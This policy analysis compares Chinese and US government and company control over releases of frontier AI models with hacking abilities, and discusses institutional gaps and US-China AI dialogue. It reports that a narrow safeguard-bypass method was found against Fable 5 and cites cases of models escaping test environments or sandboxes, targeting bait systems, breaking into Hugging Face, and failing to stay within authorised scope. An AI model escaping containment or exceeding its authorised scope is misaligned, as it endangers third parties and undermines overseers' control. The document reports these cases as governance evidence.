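The CAC's campaign against unlawful AI applications, which began in April 2026, covered hacking in at least one case. According to Sheehan, MiniMax had to add safeguards against generating malicious code as a result of the campaign. His account is some evidence that the government demanded the safeguards, not just that they came after the campaign began. The evidence is thin, though, because he does not say which product was at fault, who found the problem or how long the company had to fix it.

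The campaign dealt with applications already in use, so the CAC acted after release. The filing's tests would not have caught the problem earlier, because they don't cover hacking.

### Z.AI's review of GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights. Ding and Anderson mention no order to do this, and the export draft is an unlikely cause because it came out two months later. An official may have made a private request, but Z.AI may simply have followed security researchers' custom of warning a system's owner before publishing a flaw in it.

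The review did not remove the model's hacking ability. In Anthropic's later tests, GLM-5.3 took control of a program almost as often as Mythos Preview did. The warnings could only protect organisations that received them and made repairs before the weights came out. The number of such organisations and the amount of notice they had are not public.

As far as outsiders know, the company tested its own model, decided what to do about the results and chose the release date.

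### Chinese releases after the export draft

Three more developers changed their releases in the weeks after 16 October, when the commerce ministry proposed its export ban on malicious-code technology. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

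Ding and Anderson connect these moves to the draft and to other government signals. In early November, for instance, the NDRC said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers, and one of its officials said China intended to build security measures into the development process. The government did not tell Tencent, Moonshot or Alibaba to change a model in any of these statements.

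The timing is inconclusive. If Tencent weakened Hy4 by leaving material on hacking out of its training data, it probably decided this before 16 October, because a large model usually takes more than a few weeks to train and prepare. If it adjusted a finished model or added filters, a few weeks could have been enough. Ding and Anderson do not report which method Tencent used.

The companies also had their own reasons. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do harm. Moonshot's previous model had broken out of a British test environment in August. Alibaba may have had a commercial motive, since customers who can't download a model must pay to use it.

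The draft is the weakest explanation for Alibaba's decision. It exempts technology that is already public, which, as ChinaTalk pointed out, gave companies an incentive to release their largest models before the rules became final, yet Alibaba held back. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered with the ministry and released their models, so they apparently did not read the draft as a coded instruction to hold models back.

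The draft may still have influenced Tencent and Moonshot without anyone giving them an order. A model that was very good at writing malicious code could become illegal to export, so a developer with foreign customers had a good reason to weaken that ability in advance.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic itself decided to keep Mythos Preview off the general market. By April 2026 its staff had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model for defensive work. Anthropic was discussing the model with US officials at the time, but no law required it to consult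 them.

The government became more involved when Anthropic wanted to share the model more widely. On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed a plan to bring the number of companies with access to 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials were concerned about computing capacity as well as hackers. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* says that David Sacks and others believed Anthropic had less of it than its competitors. The NSA was already using Mythos, so officials may have worried about the government's own access, though this is a guess.

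Neither report mentions a legal power that would have let the White House block the plan. Even so, Anthropic announced no expansion until 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations after several weeks of work with its partners and the government (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The plan the White House had opposed would have added only about 70, according to The Decoder. The public record doesn't show what changed officials' minds or how much of the five-week gap was due to their objection. In October, Anthropic replaced the arrangement with three tiers of access for vetted security professionals.

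### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government used a legal power a few days after that expansion. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that would get the model to help with a wide range of hacking tasks.

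Then Amazon's researchers found a narrower method. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about it on Thursday, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, citing Politico. Amazon is both a rival of Anthropic and an investor in it. A source told Reuters that Jassy was among several technology leaders who raised concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*.

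Over roughly the next 24 hours, officials including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick tried to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily. Security researchers began checking Amazon's claim, and Trump approved the government's action despite reservations inside the White House, according to Nairametrics' *Amazon CEO's complaint triggered block on Anthropic AI models* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal. Some officials said Anthropic had seemed unwilling to work with government experts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told them the problem was limited and specific.

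The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

#### How serious the finding was

Anthropic disputed that the finding justified such a step. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a way of prompting the model that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that many weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit code. If this is right, the suspension kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests with a great deal of money at stake, and the government has not published its own.

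Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

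Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a hole in them. Outsiders can't tell what CAISI reported to Lutnick, or whether he had its findings before he sent the letter.

#### The legal power

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company it now needs a licence to export something. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Kessler said such letters, unlike licences, don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and there was no interagency review.

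The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the power extended that far. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. Export rules also cover the "release" of technology to a foreign national inside the United States. But a Fable user sees only the answers to prompts, not the weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, a process called distillation. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the rules on releases inside the country exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

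China's draft export catalogue would not control API access for foreign customers. So in this case the United States applied its export rules to a frontier model more broadly than China was proposing to.

#### How it ended

On 26 June the department let named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

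The episode put pressure on companies to follow the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days before the letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's route. Anthropic lost its model even though it had taken part in government testing before launch, which weakens the idea that a company can protect itself by cooperating.

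### The request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied and first offered GPT-5.6 only to government-approved customers. It objected, however, that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

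A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable suspension, so fear of a letter like the one Anthropic received can't fully explain why OpenAI gave in.

General access began on 9 July, about two weeks later. A White House official denied that the administration had cleared the model. In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), the official says that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". That is correct under the order's terms, but it describes this launch poorly, because the government chose the first customers.

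### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI had much more control over GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities after running its own tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

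According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed browser flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

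OpenAI then judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got past the model's own refusals, OpenAI also relied on separate classifiers and monitoring. In another test, researchers gave the models hard hacking tasks and left nearby security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted those systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did.

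OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from 3 September. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of "alpha testers", which Fortune (2026) says included the US government.

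The government had also reviewed Astra before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed that the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it," in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The public doesn't know how long officials had the model, what they found or whether they asked for changes. The documented causes of the delay are OpenAI's own test results and its pause in training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The first release came just under four weeks after the first warning.

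OpenAI then decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In late September Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Weeks earlier OpenAI had praised the first Astra for this kind of restraint. There is no public evidence of a government order. OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the model, so this is the best American example of a developer acting against its own interest because of its own tests. However, the evidence is a second-hand press report, and OpenAI could change its mind.

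### Command in China, company choice in America

| Release | Who tested | Who decided | Power used | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chatbots, 2023 | Developers and the CAC | The CAC | Early approvals that worked like licences | 3 to 6 months |
| MiniMax, 2026 | Not public | The CAC, by Sheehan's account | Campaign against unlawful applications | Not public |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | Apparently Z.AI | None known | Not public |
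| Hy4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen | Not public | Apparently the developers | None known; export draft pending | Within weeks of the draft |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Anthropic, with White House pressure on expansion | None known | About 5 weeks from reported objection to expansion |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic, two governments, private testers and Amazon | The Commerce Department, with Trump's approval | Export controls | A day to impose, 18 days to lift |
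| GPT-5.6 | Not public | OpenAI, at the government's request | None known | About 2 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI and the US government | OpenAI | None; company rules | Just under 4 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | None known | Still shelved when last reported |

Most of these releases are well known because somebody held a model back, weakened it or withdrew it. The table omits routine launches, which are far more common. SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases from nine Chinese developers alone. The table therefore can't show how often either government intervenes or which country delays a typical model longer. It also contains no rejected Chinese filings, because the CAC lists only those it accepts. The nine cases influenced one another, so they can't be treated as independent. Nobody can say what harm, if any, the delays prevented.

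Even these few cases are enough to refute the common, sweeping claim that China controls releases by command. In the later releases, as far as is known, five developers facing the same draft rules made different choices, and Z.AI acted before the draft existed. The claim does fit 2023, when companies waited for the CAC, and it roughly fits MiniMax. The CAC certainly had power over public chatbots, but mostly over their content, and developers seem to have had a good deal of freedom on hacking.

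The claim that the United States leaves releases to companies fits these cases less well than the matching claim about China. It fairly describes Astra and its successor, but officials picked GPT-5.6's first customers without any formal power to do so, and the Fable 5 letter was the most drastic government action in the table. No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have withdrawn a leading model from users worldwide at a few hours' notice.

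The comparison probably understates the Chinese government's role because its interventions are less likely to become public. The American press reported the request to OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out, and Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's private letter to Anthropic within four days. Chinese companies and officials rarely leak such things. If a ministry official called Tencent before it released Hy4, there is no public record of the call, and the table attributes the decision to Tencent.

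## Whether China is better prepared, from specialists' assessments

Chinese officials rarely explain in public how they would handle a dangerous model, so much of the debate comes from outside analysts. These analysts agree on most of the facts. Public chatbots must go through the CAC before launch, the CAC's tests mostly concern content, and no Chinese agency has the job of testing frontier models for severe risks. The analysts disagree about which of these facts would matter most if a Chinese developer trained a model that could hack almost anything.

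According to ChinaTalk, a co-founder of Z.AI predicted on X that China would match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS expects it to do so by February 2027.

### The case that China already has a channel

On ChinaTalk's podcast in summer 2026, Matt Sheehan said China had built the infrastructure to handle AI-enabled cyberattacks "about as smoothly as a country can". He had watched the Trump administration struggle from April to July, with officials still asking whether CAISI, the wider Commerce Department or the NSA was in charge. Chinese agencies also compete with each other, but developers in China know where to take a model.

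Sheehan expects the CAC to start by adding cyber tests and filters to its existing procedure. If a Chinese model suddenly reached the level of Mythos, he expects a staged release like Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The government would first use the model to repair its own systems and critical infrastructure. Selected companies would get access next, followed by a wider release and perhaps eventually open weights. He bases this partly on documents by influential Chinese thinkers, which are not government plans.

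Kevin Xu, who writes the technology newsletter Interconnected, found this reasonable. He pointed out that China was already writing rules on synthetic content before ChatGPT. A model like Mythos can work through a project of 10, 20 or 50 steps over hours or weeks, which makes it useful for repairing systems as well as attacking them. He therefore expects a delay while banks, regulated industries and operators of public infrastructure make repairs. He admitted he had no idea whom a developer should call for permission to release a model in the United States.

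An office that companies already deal with is an advantage in an emergency. But the podcast's host, Jordan Schneider, described an awkward case in which a developer under competitive pressure simply publishes a much stronger model. Sheehan doubted that this would happen, although he acknowledged that the required tests don't cover cyber.

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August was fairly close to Schneider's case. The company relied on its own security review before it published the weights of a model that nearly matched Mythos Preview in one of Anthropic's hacking tests. There is no public sign that the CAC ran a cyber test or that Chinese banks got the model early. Officials may have been involved privately. If they weren't, the first Chinese model to come near Mythos on a hacking test was released without going through the channel that Sheehan and Xu were counting on.

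### The case that both countries have a gap

Asia Society's China centre says a government needs five things to handle frontier models: technical evaluation, national-security review, an assessment of the effects on industry, diplomacy, and a decision by top political leaders. No institution in China or the United States combines all five, which creates the expertise-authority gap.

Asia Society's most specific claim about China concerns working relationships. CnAISDA, the Chinese network, seems to get on well with the leading Chinese laboratories, but Asia Society doesn't see testers there working as closely with developers as CAISI's have in the United States. Chinese technical institutes also appear to lack the ties to cybersecurity, biosecurity and police bodies that they would need to test models in controlled or classified conditions. If this is right, the CAC can't just borrow a complete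 testing team. For example, researchers in Shanghai could run a hacking test, but they might not know what the result meant for a real power grid.

The evidence is thinner here than for the formal division of powers, because such ties could easily exist in secret.

Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. They say the Chinese government faces no such political obstacle, but many of China's best technical people work at research institutes that can't demand a company's strongest model, inspect its internal records or make it change anything.

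They also report that the government has sent CAC and NDRC officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. They don't say when this happened or which laboratories were involved, but their account is some evidence that officials contact laboratories privately, a possibility the release cases left open. Sheehan could point out that the right agencies evidently knew whom to visit. Asia Society could reply that the officials had no test on which to base a decision.

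Lizzi Lee works at Asia Society's China centre, so her article isn't independent support for the centre's view. She and Simon Hedlin don't call for a single new agency either. They would have the CAC set safety expectations, technical bodies build and check the tests, and the NDRC weigh the economic effects. They would also require developers to maintain testing teams and test their strongest models before release.

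### The case for divided responsibility

Paul Triolo, another of the centre's contributors, takes a more favourable view of the division of labour. After the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026, he wrote in Asia Society's report that asking where China's AI safety institute was may have been the wrong question. He sees Beijing as often using overlapping institutions for strategic technologies, including semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology. In AI safety, Shanghai is building much of the testing infrastructure while scholars in Beijing work out which risks to test for.

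Triolo's best example is the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its OpenCompass platform covers hundreds of benchmarks, and its staff learn things from training their own models that they couldn't learn by querying someone else's. But he says the laboratory falls short of a national evaluator because it would be judging competitors, and he found little public evidence that it can demand unreleased models or that its results affect approvals.

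Asia Society's own guide to Chinese officials gives a less favorable explanation of the overlap. It calls the system "fragmented by design" and describes political networks that check one another's authority. This arrangement may suit Xi because it stops any one official from controlling AI, but it may also work badly in an emergency.

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, defends the gradual approach to regulation. She writes in the same WAIC report that since 2023 regulators have tried to identify new risks, issue narrow bans quickly and avoid discouraging developers who act in good faith. For open-weight models, she expects more work on risk tiers, testing before deployment and monitoring afterward, and sees little reason for a blanket ban. She cites strong models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as evidence that regulation hasn't prevented progress. The models support that point,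 but they provide little evidence about whether the same rules would stop a dangerous release.

DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Chinese scholars at a forum in Hong Kong opposed slowing AI development, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published new calls for caution on 30 November. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national AI advisory committee, put development above everything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI development strategy, wanted safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University agreed that AI had begun to help improve itself, but he didn't think development should slow down.

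These are arguments against a slowdown, and none of the three defended splitting the work among many agencies. Their proposals would make a specialised tester more useful, because someone has to identify the systems that can change their own goals before officials can restrict them. Aviation is also a strange model for divided responsibility, because an aviation authority certifies a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers.

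Chinese officials have not offered much defence either. In his December article in *Qiushi*, the CAC's director treated the involvement of several departments as a problem that needed better coordination.

### What laboratories told visitors in Shanghai

Alvin Wang Graylin, who also went to the July conference for Asia Society, heard that laboratories follow the government's safety rules and already find them burdensome. Contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons got little attention. The laboratories largely did not prioritize loss of control, although some safety institutions were becoming more interested in it. Triolo heard safety discussed more seriously than a year earlier.

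This supports Sheehan's case in one way, because a company that treats safety as compliance will run a hacking test if the CAC requires one. But the outcome then depends heavily on whether officials know what to require, which is Asia Society's concern.

Laboratory leaders also told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to keep model weights private. That same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering tighter export controls, after meetings with companies about restricting foreign access to the strongest models. Graylin suggested that the laboratories might not know about the plan, officials might disagree about it, or the plan might be narrower than a general move to closed weights. The October export draft fits the last explanation best because it proposes automatic licences for open releases, but it doesn't rule out the other two.

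Conversations like these are good evidence of what people in the industry want foreigners to hear. The visitors didn't name most of their contacts, many of whom wanted the US government to take Chinese companies off its sanctions lists. Even a candid engineer may not know what the Ministry of State Security tests.

### Where the specialists really disagree

The CAC, a content regulator, could quickly add a cyber requirement by asking developers for their own hacking scores or putting another few hundred questions in the standard. It would need much longer to build practice networks, recruit people who can judge an attack, and learn to recognise a developer's badly designed test. Sheehan thinks TC260's new working group on AI safety could become an important centre for this work. But when he spoke in the summer, the filing still had no cyber test, even though the CAC had been widening its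 focus for about two years. This is a reason to doubt that the technical expertise will develop quickly, though a real shock could speed things up.

The disagreement about coordination depends partly on what developers can do while officials are still arguing. The developer of a new public chatbot waits until officials agree, as the industry did in 2023, but the present rules may let a developer publish weights on a foreign platform in the meantime. The orderly delay Xu describes is therefore much more plausible for a new chatbot than for weights published abroad.

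The US government's poor organisation doesn't necessarily make it slow. Officials acted against Fable 5 in roughly a day, without an interagency review, though they may have acted on a weak case.

American experience suggests that authority is harder to build than expertise. The Commerce Department's centre could test models well by 2025, but it still can't delay a release, and Congress would have to pass a law to let it do so. In China, an instruction from Cai Qi might be enough to give the Shanghai laboratory or CNCERT access to unreleased models. On paper, China is closer to combining expertise with authority, which is the best argument for Sheehan and Xu's view. But it could have given that instruction at any time since 2023, and no such instruction is public. Officials who want faster growth may not want to give a tester the power to interrupt it.

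### The US-China dialogue

Talks between the two governments offer a practical test of whether each country has officials with both technical knowledge and authority. A country that had such officials could send them to the same meeting.

The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Sheehan, China's foreign ministry led a team that also included MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the party's foreign affairs commission. The American team came from the National Security Council, the State Department and, he believes, Commerce. The channel lapsed after the US presidency changed hands. Asia Society mainly blames its reliance on generalists who had neither the technical capacity nor the authority to deal with frontier models. That explanation is only partly convincing, because China brought the CAC, its main AI regulator, and the Trump administration might well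 have dropped a better-staffed channel too.

China announced a new dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Washington had not issued a parallel statement when Asia Society wrote its analysis.

Trade officials took the next steps. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two sides had discussed AI during economic consultations. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* treats this as the first round and names Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as its chairs. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that later that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to set up the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, with another round in November.

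On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the Chinese department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*. Her answer suggests that the foreign ministry, which led in 2024, no longer did, though spokespeople often avoid questions.

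#### What the incident channel still needs

Such a channel needs an agreed definition of an incident, someone on duty, and a procedure for responding to a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements didn't cover who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

Lee and Hedlin think the American and Chinese governments may have no useful information to send each other. If an American company's AI agent broke into a hospital's computers in Chengdu, California might require the company to tell the state's emergency office, but no federal law specifically requires it to tell the officials who would warn Beijing. Those officials might first hear about it from the Chinese government.

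In Shanghai, Graylin heard a sensible proposal for countries whose institutions differ. China and the United States could agree on common terms, a form for reports and thresholds for urgent warnings, while keeping their own laws. The precedent would be the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which worked even though Washington and Moscow expected to remain adversaries.

#### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits on the technology. Asked what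 "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026).

None of this dealt with testing before release, although Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices on it. Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. UDN reported that the governments had set the next round for 27 November, but in early December there was no confirmation that it had taken place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

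The two sides may also want to discuss different risks. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary from the state-run China Economic Net, supports better risk assessment and mentions keeping systems controllable, but the dangers it lists are false information, privacy leaks, biased algorithms and malicious use. If American officials wanted to compare hacking tests, much of the discussion might be about other subjects.

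### Who could sit opposite CAISSI

Sheehan would choose the CAC and its technical bodies for a working group on testing, but he thinks the NDRC or the foreign ministry's arms control department is more likely to lead the whole Chinese delegation. He notes that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack power, and that powerful officials often lack the experience or the wish to talk to them.

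| Possible counterpart | What it could bring | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| CAC, with CNCERT and TC260 | Authority over filings and a line to Cai Qi | Little experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
| NDRC | A coordinating role and ties to He Lifeng | Not mainly a technical agency |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Hands-on testing | No known power over other developers |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Evaluation research | US trade restrictions |
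| CnAISDA | Contacts with leading scientists and laboratories | No testing of its own and no regulatory power |

Choosing an American representative is also difficult. Asia Society notes that CAISI's reports on Chinese companies make it a politically sensitive partner. The NSA has more influence, but the two governments are unlikely to start by having an intelligence agency exchange information about hacking.

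Asia Society thinks the two sides might find nuclear, biological and chemical misuse easier to discuss than cyberattacks, because neither wants third parties to get help with such weapons. That makes diplomatic sense, but Graylin heard little interest in these risks from the Chinese side. Testing also raises a problem, because Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system itself, and officials in Washington can easily take that as a request for American technology.

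The dialogue's slow progress fits Asia Society's view but doesn't rule out Sheehan's. He expects domestic action to matter more than agreements between the two countries, and a government could be well prepared at home while handling foreign talks badly.

### What would favour each view

Most of these judgements are predictions by people who know the system well but have not seen it handle a comparable emergency. A few more interviews wouldn't settle much, because officials might not know how their superiors would react either. The response to an actual emergency would be much better evidence.

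Sheehan and Xu's view would be much better supported if the CAC held back a Chinese model after a practical hacking test, gave banks and power companies time to fix their systems, and then allowed its release. A new cyber section in the filing standard would be weaker evidence, especially if it only listed questions the model should refuse.

Asia Society's view would be stronger if a Chinese institute found a dangerous ability before release and the developer published the weights anyway because nobody with authority acted in time. A public disagreement over a particular model between agencies such as the CAC and the NDRC would also support it. A harmful release that nobody expected would show a lack of testing, but not that good testers had lacked power.

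Dividing responsibility among institutes and ministries would look much better if one institute found a serious problem, another confirmed it, and the relevant ministry got the developer to fix it before release. If the government set up a central agency with the right to test unreleased models, it would suggest that China's leaders no longer thought this arrangement was enough.
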